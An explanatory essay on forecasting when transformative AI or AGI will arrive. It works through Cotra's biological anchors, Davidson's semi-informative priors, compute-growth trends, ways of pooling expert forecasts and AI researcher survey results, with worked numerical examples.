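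The last row needs some explanation. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains step by step, treats each year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Each failure is therefore evidence that the problem is hard, and the surer the forecaster was of her initial estimate, the less a failure changes it. If she began with a chance of 1 in 100 a year and held that estimate loosely, a hundred failed years lower it to 1 in 200. If she held it ten times as firmly, they lower it only to 1 in 110. A loosely held forecast with a median of 19 years implies a first-year chance of 1 in 20. After nine failures the chance is 1 in 29, and the median date has moved two years later for every year that passed.

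The fixed chance is only a rough assumption. Epoch AI points out that if the clock starts in ancient times, the model makes AGI as likely in any ancient year as it is now. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted attempts by calendar years and 15 percent when he counted them by growth in compute. The lesson about failure still holds despite these problems. Ord similarly says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that AGI needs new ideas as well. A forecaster who agrees should move her median by more than the log-normal rows show.

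### When a receding median is a bad sign

These shifts seem to break a rule of consistent belief. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), people who update on evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update. Yet the σ = 1 forecaster knows today that by 2035 her median will probably have moved later.

The rule applies to probabilities and need not hold for medians. She now gives a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2045. There is a 23 percent chance that AI arrives by 2035, which would raise that estimate to 100 percent, and a 77 percent chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 35 percent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50 percent, because the possibility of one large increase balances the more likely series of small decreases. Similarly, as the searcher opens empty drawers,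 the chance that the letter is in the desk at all falls from 80 percent to 33 percent, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises.

A median that moves back further than the original forecast implies is more suspicious. If the σ = 0.5 forecaster reaches the end of 2035 and announces a new median of 2054, she has chosen a date that she originally gave a 78 percent chance of being late enough. The passage of time alone would move her median only to late 2046. Either she has learned something else in those years or her original spread was too small. The second explanation becomes more likely if this happens repeatedly. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent interval accepts a 10 percent chance that it will run out before the event happens. If she sets a new interval each time the last one runs out, the chance of three running out in a row is one in a thousand.

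Forecasters' medians also change for reasons other than time passing without AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's published record, Eli Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Four years without AGI would have pushed his median later on their own, but new evidence outweighed that effect. By January 2026 his median had moved later again, to 2035.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in December 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. If we put the first median in the middle of 2027 and assume σ = 1, three years without AGI would by themselves have moved it to early 2030. That doesn't fully explain the change. His median stayed at 2027 until early 2025, though the passage of time alone should already have pushed it back by then, and he then gave other reasons for moving it, mainly an argument about the gap between benchmarks and full automation. Still, the calculation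 shows that a slip of three and a half years needn't embarrass someone with a wide distribution. The public may see it differently. In its March essay, Forethought predicted that some people would treat the views behind *AI 2027* as discredited once 2027 came, because so many of them had heard the year as a sharp prediction.

An uneventful 2035 would be only weak evidence for the 10 percent forecaster. She gave that outcome a 90 percent chance and the constant-hazard forecaster gave it 72 percent, so someone who had trusted them equally should then trust her only slightly more, by about 56 to 44. Checking intermediate predictions would be more informative. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found progress running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. A forecaster who expects the hazard to rise sharply after 2035 could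 likewise list what should and shouldn't have happened by 2030.

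## Why uncertainty about what AI requires gives a wide range of dates

Much of the spread in AI forecasts comes from not knowing how much computing power or research AI requires. Serious estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI differ by a factor of a billion or more, and nobody can yet run the experiment that would show which is right. Forecasters turn these estimates into dates by calculating how long compute will take to grow to the required level. If compute grows tenfold a year, AI that needs ten thousand times as much as developers use today is four years away, while AI that needs a hundred million times as much is eight years away.

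More generally, if AI needs R times today's compute, and compute grows by g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, the wait is

log₁₀(R) / g years.

A range of ten orders of magnitude in the compute AI might require gives a 10-year range of dates if compute grows tenfold a year, a 25-year range if it grows 2.5-fold, and a 33-year range if it only doubles.

The growing quantity in these models is usually effective compute, which includes better algorithms as well as more hardware. If a new method trains an equally good AI model with half the computation, effective compute doubles even if the hardware stays the same.

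### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, estimates when a developer will first be able to afford the compute to train a transformative model. When she posted it as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux and asked people not to spread the key graphs on social media. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined "transformative" as making economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy grows about 32 percent a year and doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

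Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The question has several reasonable answers, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022) gives the median requirement for each anchor and the weight she put on it.

| Anchor | What it assumes AI needs | Median requirement | Weight |
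|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
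| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors suggests | – | 10% |

The three horizon anchors differ in how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. About a second is enough for predicting the next word of a text, but learning to manage a long project might take months. Cotra estimated how many examples a brain-sized network would need and multiplied by the length of each. She didn't know which length was right, so she used a log-uniform distribution within each anchor's band of lengths. Together the bands span nine orders of magnitude, from one second to a billion seconds, and she considered this the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

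The other anchors needed rough guesses too. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, the direct calculation gave 10²⁷ FLOP, but she raised it tenfold, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Including the uncertainty within each anchor, Epoch AI puts the range of requirements at about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP.

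To turn compute requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, effective compute takes 23 years to grow from the lifetime anchor's median to the long-horizon anchor's.

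The model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her estimate for 2036, then 16 years away, was 15 percent, even though her median was about 30 years away. She thought the model's probabilities were somewhat too high for early dates, because it ignored unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would have had time to find other routes to AI.

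Daniel Kokotajlo, reviewing Cotra's draft, called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, though he thought the requirements should be substantially lower. He argued that people who think data is the real bottleneck can still use the method if they put more probability on high requirements and replace the trend in algorithms with one in data gathering. Later forecasts have kept the structure of Cotra's method but not her numbers. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the original AI Futures Model also set an effective-compute requirement for its Automated Coder, but derived it from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Ege Erdil sets his threshold on the compute for running AI instead of training it.

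### How Cotra's dates moved

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) more than doubled her probability of transformative AI by 2036, to 35 percent. She gave 15 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050, and her median moved to 2040. The main reason was that she now required less of a transformative model. In 2020 she had imagined that it would have to do almost everything remote workers do, particularly scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting AI could then help automate the rest. That needs a smaller model and shorter horizons. She had also found that her starting figure for compute per dollar was nearly ten times too low.

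Some readers objected that the new forecast gave almost 4 percentage points of probability a year to the late 2030s but only 1 point a year to the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on compute was growing quickly from a low base and couldn't keep doing so for decades, so each year of rapid growth would reach more of the possible compute requirements than a later year would. One reader accepted this but pointed out that nobody knows when the rapid growth will end, and that allowing for this would make the drop in probability more gradual.

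The biggest error in the 2020 model was the growth rate of effective compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that it has grown about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra expected 3.6-fold. She was close on spending and the price of compute, but algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of the 30 percent she expected. Her main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition, a fairly easy task on which most of the simple improvements had already been made. She said in the report that she had researched this part least.

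OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows steadily at 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the anchor in 2041, but growth of 10.7-fold a year gets it there in 2031, ten years earlier. John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, written by Tom Davidson, and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

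Cotra's model was still too confident, even with 28 orders of magnitude of uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed that this was because Cotra used a distribution for the requirement but single values for several of the growth rates. The wait depends on both, and an error in growth affects every date in the forecast.

According to Wiblin, by February 2026 Cotra expected that in the early 2030s AI would beat the best human experts at any remote computer task. Her 2020 report used a different milestone, so the two dates aren't directly comparable.

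### A worked example with a 2045 median

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI needs somewhere between today's effective compute and 10¹⁷ times as much, with equal probability for each order of magnitude. She expects effective compute to grow tenfold a year through 2030 and twofold a year after that.

Effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude by the end of 2030 and by 0.30 orders a year after that, so total growth reaches 5.5 orders by the end of 2035. The probability by then is 5.5/17, or 32 percent. A probability of 50 percent requires 8.5 orders of growth, and the 4.5 orders still needed after 2030 take 15 years, so her median is the end of 2045. Her 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2068.

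The early probability is high because effective compute grows fastest at first. The probability is 24 percent for the four years through 2030, compared with 18 percent for the whole decade from 2036 to 2045. If effective compute instead grew by a steady factor of 2.8 a year, the median would be the same, but the probability by 2035 would be only 24 percent.

The forecast depends a good deal on when the slowdown begins. If tenfold growth ends two years earlier, in 2028, the median moves to 2050 and the probability by 2035 falls to 24 percent. If it lasts through 2032, the median moves to 2041 and the probability by 2035 rises to 41 percent.

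The example gives almost 6 percent probability to 2027 alone. A forecaster who finds that too high can raise the lowest possible requirement and lower the highest by the same factor, which leaves the median at 2045.

| Least that AI could need, as a multiple of today's effective compute | Most that AI could need | Probability by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁷ | 32% |
| 100 | 10¹⁵ | 27% |
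| 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 23% |
| 10,000 | 10¹³ | 17% |
| 57,000 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 10% |

To get down to 10 percent, she has to be certain that 57,000 times today's effective compute won't be enough and that 1.7 trillion times will be. That range still spans seven and a half orders of magnitude, but it rules out any arrival before the middle of 2033 or after the middle of 2058.

In the example, a 2045 median puts the forecaster's median requirement near 10³⁹ FLOP, well above Cotra's long-horizon anchor. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. At the example's growth rates, effective compute then passes the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor in about 2028, the medium-horizon anchor in 2030, the long-horizon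 anchor in 2038 and the evolution anchor in 2051. With growth this fast, someone who still expects AI around 2045 must think that it needs far more compute than Cotra thought likely in 2020, or that something other than compute will delay it.

### How fast compute is growing, and why it should slow

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth came from higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023.

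AI spending can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is increasing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $10 trillion a year, around a third of current US annual output.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of them. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI says hints of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Companies can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that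 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and projects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity will grow about fourfold this year. If these companies kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would use all of it in about three years.

Longer training runs are another source of growth that will end. Epoch AI found that the length of leading runs has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on current trends companies will reach that limit around 2027. Fivefold annual growth would then fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips to make up the difference.

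Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors putting in hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see what one generation of AI earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), published the same month, is more optimistic. It argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably keep growing exponentially to 2030. Both papers could be right, because compute can grow exponentially at a lower rate. But they show that even one research group hasn't settled on a date for the slowdown.

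Algorithms might keep improving quickly after hardware slows. Whitfill and colleagues argue that they won't. In their model, developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Let C be the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the factor by which algorithms multiply the value of training compute. Over time, the growth rates settle into the relation

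growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E,

where λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The length of task that AI can complete depends on A × C. If C and E grow together, the growth rate of task length is therefore a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute at about the same slope in both families, and a single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Whitfill and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

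In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, the model's date for AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033. The delay is longer for harder tasks, because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown. A slowdown therefore postpones late dates more than early ones, which widens the distribution.

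This model also suggests that the twofold growth in the worked example is reasonable. If spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, by 49 percent a year, which is about a quarter of the recent fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows about twofold a year. The weak point is the assumption that researchers, human or AI, don't limit algorithmic progress. If AI can do research well enough to speed up progress without more compute, the model no longer applies and growth could stay fast or increase.

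### What seventy years without AI imply

A forecaster who doesn't trust any estimate of the requirement can use the 70 years that AI research has already gone without producing AGI. A simple rule says that if something hasn't happened in t₀ years of trying, the probability that it still won't have happened after another t years is

S(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 70 years without AGI, the probability that it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2035 is 70/79, which leaves an 11 percent chance that it has. The median wait always equals the time already spent, so the median arrival date is the end of 2096. The 80 percent interval runs from 2034 to 2656.

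The rule is close to one that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and every chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at first, then after n failures the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding and an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of failing. When we multiply the chances of failure over t further trials, most terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + t + 1) as the chance that all t fail. For n = 70, this is nearly the same as the formula above.

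The result depends heavily on the starting date. A forecaster who thinks serious attempts began only in 2000 counts 26 years of failure, so she gets a 26 percent chance of success by 2035 and a median of 2052.

Worse, Laplace's rule gives implausibly high probabilities at the start. In Epoch AI's example, it would have given the founders of the field in 1956 a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. It also gives different answers if a trial is a day instead of a year.

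### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) keeps Laplace's approach but replaces the assumptions that cause these problems. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much time, labour and compute went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

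The forecaster first chooses when the trials begin. Davidson gave some weight to 2000 as well as 1956. She then sets the first-trial probability, the chance of success she would have given the first year of research before seeing any results. To choose this probability, Davidson looked at the history of ambitious technologies that scientists were explicitly trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and thought it would be hard to defend anything above 1 in 50 or below 1 in 3,000.

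She must also decide how quickly failures should lower her estimate. In Davidson's preferred version, a first-trial probability of 1 in X gives about a 50 percent chance of success within the first X years. After n failures, the chance of success within the next t years is then

t / (X − 1 + n + t).

For X = 300, with 64 failures by the end of 2020, the formula gives a probability of 16/379, or 4 percent, for the 16 years to the end of 2036. Laplace's rule is the same formula with X = 2, and gives 20 percent.

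If the calculation starts from the end of 2026, X = 300 gives a 2.4 percent probability of AGI by the end of 2035. X = 50, the most optimistic value that Davidson thought defensible, gives only 7 percent.

Besides calendar years, Davidson counts as a trial each 1 percent increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, or in the compute used for the largest AI system. Counting percentage increases makes sense for someone who doesn't know even roughly how much effort AGI needs. It raises the estimates because the number of researchers and the amount of compute have been increasing so quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year, there are about 160 trials a year. If it grew only as fast as chips improve, there would be about 40, so a slowdown in compute growth affects this model as well.

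Davidson combined these versions, along with some probability that AGI is impossible, and shifted weight towards those under which AGI was less likely to have been developed already.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a 1956 start (the rest is on 2000) | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Calendar-year trials (initial weight) | 50% | 30% | 10% |
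| Researcher-year trials (initial weight) | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Compute trials (initial weight) | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| AGI is impossible (initial weight) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson's central forecast is extremely wide but still gives less than 10 percent by 2036, which is possible because its median lies beyond 2100. With calendar-year trials, the median wait is X − 1 + n years. The probability by the end of 2035 is below 10 percent exactly when this wait is more than 81 years, which puts the median later than 2107. A late median doesn't guarantee a low probability by 2036, though. Davidson's high estimate also has a median beyond 2100, and it gives 18 percent by 2036.

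This makes it hard for someone with a 2045 median to use his 8 percent. She would have to accept his probability for 2036 while rejecting the 20 percent for 2100 that comes from the same assumptions. She also couldn't get a 2045 median by choosing a different first-trial probability. If the trials are calendar years since 1956, seventy failures put the median about seventy years away or more, however optimistic the field's founders were about the first year. Her median and any low probability she gives to the next nine years must therefore come from other evidence, such as the progress of AI systems.

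### Research as a series of identical trials

The obvious objection is that research, unlike repeated rolls of a die, builds on earlier results. A researcher in 1960, using the computers of the time, had essentially no chance of building AGI.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is false but thinks his conclusions don't depend on it. The same numbers follow if AGI takes a fixed amount of work and the forecaster doesn't know how much. Suppose that in 1956 she put the chance of AGI taking more than n years at 299/(299 + n). That gives an 81.0 percent chance of more than 70 years and a 79.1 percent chance of more than 79. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of at least another nine is 79.1/81.0, or 97.6 percent, which leaves the same 2.4 percent for arrival by 2035. This version doesn't treat each year as a separate random trial. On this reading, Davidson does much the same as Cotra, spreading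 probability over an unknown requirement and asking how soon the inputs will reach it. He argues that the family of distributions is flexible enough, and that the choice of inputs matters far more than the choice of family.

He also tried models in which researchers must reach several goals one after another. These gave much lower probabilities for the first decades of AI research, but similar ones for 2036 because he made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already reached.

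That reply is convincing only for a forecaster who doesn't know how far along the research is. Davidson himself writes that a very low probability by 2036 might be justified if we can measure the distance to AGI and the speed of progress. In 2022 Epoch AI listed the omission of this evidence as a reason to think that his near-term figures were too high, because the AI of the time was so far from AGI. The same kind of evidence now supports higher near-term figures. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (February 2026), Cotra wrote that AI still seemed worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity, but that for the first time she saw no solid trend she could extrapolate to rule out the full automation of AI research within the year. She put the chance of full automation in that time at about 10 percent, and thought it much more likely in the following three to five years.

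## How curve fitting and combining opinions change the left tail

A forecaster who finds both Cotra's model and Davidson's plausible doesn't have to choose between them. She can treat each as a description of a world she might be living in, decide how likely each world is, and add up the results. The sum is a mixture. With one world in which AI comes fast and another in which it comes slowly, the probability of arrival by a given date is

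P = w × F_fast + (1 − w) × F_slow,

where w is the weight she puts on the fast world, and F_fast and F_slow are the chances of arrival by that date in each.

Suppose a forecaster gives a fast world a weight of 20 percent and a slow world 80 percent, and thinks AI would have a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2035 in the fast world. Her overall probability of arrival by then is at least 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent, even if arrival by 2035 is impossible in the slow world. If the chances by the end of 2045 are 90 percent in the fast world and 40 percent in the slow one, her overall probability is 18 + 32 = 50 percent, so her median is 2045. If she later halves the slow world's 40 percent, her probability by 2045 falls to 34 percent and her median moves later, but the fast world still contributes 12 percent by 2035.

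To get her probability of AI by 2035 below 10 percent, she has to put less than one sixth of her weight on the fast world. If the slow world has a 5 percent chance of AI by then, she has to put less than one eleventh on the fast world.

A mixture can also have a very late median and a fair chance of early arrival, which a log-normal can have only if it is implausibly wide. In a 2023 review, Epoch AI averaged five published models, using weights chosen by its staff. Cotra's biological anchors model got half the weight and reached a 10 percent chance of arrival in 2031, while three of the other four models had medians after 2100. The weighted average had a median of 2089 but reached a 10 percent chance in 2032.

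### Ord's argument from disagreement

In Forethought's March essay, Ord argues that people should respond to persistent expert disagreement about AI timelines with a broad distribution. He reasons that anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that well-informed people outside that range see things more clearly than she does, even though someone equally well placed to judge has an even chance of doing so. He adds that the experts come from different fields, and no one person can properly assess all their evidence and rules of thumb.

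Ord's second reason is that many of the experts have broad distributions, so deferring to just one of them would still leave a wide range. He plots 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped substantially, and he thinks mixing the three would be a reasonable approach.

The argument supports a broad distribution more directly than it supports a high probability by 2035. If half the experts said 2060 and the other half said 2160, a mixture of their views would be very broad but might put almost no probability before 2035. The left tail is substantial only because some credible experts put much of their probability on early dates. An objection to Ord therefore affects the left tail if it gives a reason to discount those experts in particular.

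One such objection is that experts share sources. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that all six authors, including Kokotajlo, now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. This milestone, which differs from the one in Ord's example, means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The six were responding to an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of AI. If METR is wrong, all six may be wrong, and a reader who treated them as independent experts would be counting one estimate six times.

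Suppose five colleagues who share their evidence each give 60 percent by 2035, and five unconnected forecasters each give 5 percent. The average of the ten is 32.5 percent. Counting the colleagues as one forecaster lowers it to about 14 percent, a large correction that still leaves the probability above 10 percent. Shared sources should also increase overall uncertainty. If everyone relies on the same compute trends, everyone could be wrong in the same direction, and the true date could fall outside the range of published opinion.

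Experts on timelines are also self-selected. People who expect AI soon have more reason to forecast it, so published forecasts probably lean early. With the same 60 and 5 percent, though, the average falls below 10 percent only if the early camp deserves less than one eleventh of the weight. If that camp makes up half of those who publish, its members would have to be more than ten times as likely to publish as everyone else for its proper weight to be that low. That is possible but would need evidence. Surveys that find respondents in other ways are a partial check. Some are sent to everyone who has published at certain conferences, and others use panels recruited across professions, like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

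A critic could also deny that the experts are equally reliable, as Ord's "half the time" assumes. A forecaster with good reason to trust the late camp more should give it more weight, but such reasons are hard to find because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. When Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how far they trusted each of the five models, the weights they gave Cotra's ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. The combined models give about a 41 percent chance of AI by 2050 with the highest weight and 16 percent with the lowest. The chance by 2030 changes much less, from 7 percent to 5.

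Ord's argument holds up fairly well for someone without special knowledge of the subject. To give less than a 10 percent chance by 2035, she would need a reason to think the early camp has less than about a one in ten chance of being right.

### Three ways of pooling the same forecasts

Ord's suggestion amounts to averaging the experts' probabilities, and other ways of combining opinions produce quite different left tails. The example below combines the forecasts of five invented forecasters in three ways.

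| | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 90% |
| Ben | 8% | 55% |
| Carla | 5% | 50% |
| David | 2% | 30% |
| Emil | 1% | 20% |
| **Average of probabilities** | 15% | 49% |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 6% | 51% |
| **Median of probabilities** | 5% | 50% |

To take the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability. The odds by 2035 range from 0.01 for Emil to 1.5 for Anna. Their geometric mean is 0.068, which is a probability of 6 percent.

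All three methods put the group's median at about 2045, but the average gives more than twice as much probability to 2035 as either of the others. Anna supplies 12 of its 15 percentage points. The median would still be 5 percent if she had said 99 percent. A journalist might report only the median of the five medians, which is 2045, Carla's date. That figure would be the same if all five had agreed with Carla exactly.

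The geometric mean takes some account of Anna's estimate, but it is just as sensitive to people who are confident that the probability is low. If Emil lowers his estimate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the average hardly changes, while the geometric mean falls from 6.3 percent to 2.6 percent. If he says zero, the geometric mean becomes zero whatever the others think.

Epoch AI used both methods. It averaged the models because each starts from different assumptions, and a model's weight represents the chance that its assumptions are right, as in the example of the fast and slow worlds. For the personal forecasts of experts and forecasting groups, it used the geometric mean of odds, because those people had already taken everything they knew into account and it regarded this method as good forecasting practice. One argument for working with odds is that independent pieces of evidence multiply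 them. On that scale, the step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is as big as the step from 10 percent to 53 percent, so a forecaster who has the evidence to say 0.1 percent should count for a lot.

It is hard to know whether people who give tiny probabilities have that evidence. Adamczewski tried the geometric mean on answers from a survey of AI researchers, after limiting how extreme the answers could be. The result roughly matched the simple average when he raised everything below 10 percent to 10 and lowered everything above 90 percent to 90. He thought this showed an extreme amount of distrust in the answers, since the survey itself had asked people for their 10 and 90 percent dates. The same limits give 16 percent by 2035 for the five invented forecasters, close to their average of 15.

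Taking the average or the geometric mean of several forecasts often gives the same result. The five personal and group forecasts in Epoch AI's review ranged from 12 to 29 percent by 2030, and both methods give 24 percent. The results differ much more when some people say 60 percent and others say 1 percent. The average is then right for a reader who thinks one camp is correct but can't tell which. A reader who thinks each forecaster has different evidence has a case for the geometric mean, which may give a figure below 10 percent.

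### A left tail that nobody stated

Epoch AI pooled several forecasts, including one from 2021 in which Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. To get a full curve, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with two adjustable parameters, to the 2060 and 2100 figures and left out the 2036 one. The fitted curve gives 10 percent by 2024 and 24 percent by 2030. Epoch AI warned that it expected the fit to miss important aspects of Karnofsky's views.

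A log-normal does much the same. From 2021, the median wait is 39 years and the wait until 2100 is 79. Two thirds of the standard bell curve lies below 0.431, so

σ = ln(79/39) / 0.431 = 1.64,

and the probability by 2036, 15 years after the forecast, is Φ(ln(15/39)/1.64), or 28 percent. That doesn't strictly contradict "more than 10 percent", but a man who believed 28 percent would probably have said something else.

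The fitted log-normal's early probability comes from Karnofsky's estimates for late dates. His curve climbs slowly after 2060, gaining only 17 points in 40 years. A log-normal can climb that slowly only if it is very wide, and because it is symmetrical in ratios, it has to be equally wide on the early side. But Karnofsky's curve might instead climb slowly because he thought there was a fair chance that AI would take many centuries or never come.

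If we assign 30 percent to "never" and spread the other 70 percent over a log-normal with a median of 27 years and a σ of 0.64, the resulting curve passes through the same two points.

| Curve through 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100 | By 2030 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 24% | just over 30% |
| Log-normal | 19% | 28% |
| Log-normal, with a 30% chance of "never" | 3% | 12% |

The last curve fits all three of Karnofsky's figures well, which shows that his figures for later dates do little to constrain his probability for 2030. Other curves would fit too, so this one isn't necessarily his actual view. If his real figure for 2030 were 7 percent instead of 24, Epoch AI's pooled forecast for that year would fall by about three percentage points.

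This also limits the earlier log-normal calculations. They are most reliable when a forecaster has given an 80% interval, because its early end fixes the left side of the curve. If she has given only a median and a later date, she has said almost nothing about the next decade, and any early probability in her fitted curve comes from the formula.

### What AI researchers said in the surveys

The largest body of opinion on these dates comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks about two milestones. The first is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, is when they can do the same for every occupation. For both, AI Impacts asks respondents to consider whether the milestone is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts the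 machines.

Each respondent gives three points on a curve. Half get three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and name the number of years until each. The others get three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and name the probability for each. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, then average the curves year by year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, from 2016, calls the result a "mixture" distribution. It is the same mixture as before, with equal weight on every respondent. Together, the 352 researchers gave a 10 percent chance of machines doing every task within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45.

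The next two rounds gave these dates.

| Survey | Replies | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) first reported the 2022 median for tasks as 2059, which moved by a year after the analysts cleaned the data again. The 2023 figures are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which also gives 2037 as the 10 percent date for every occupation.

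In 2023, the researchers' pooled forecast for tasks had a median close to 2045, but it reached 10 percent in 2027 and 20 percent in 2031. Their forecast for occupations didn't reach 10 percent until 2037. Whether AI researchers give more or less than 10 percent by 2035 therefore depends on which of two very similar questions they were asked. Articles mostly report the forecast for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both.

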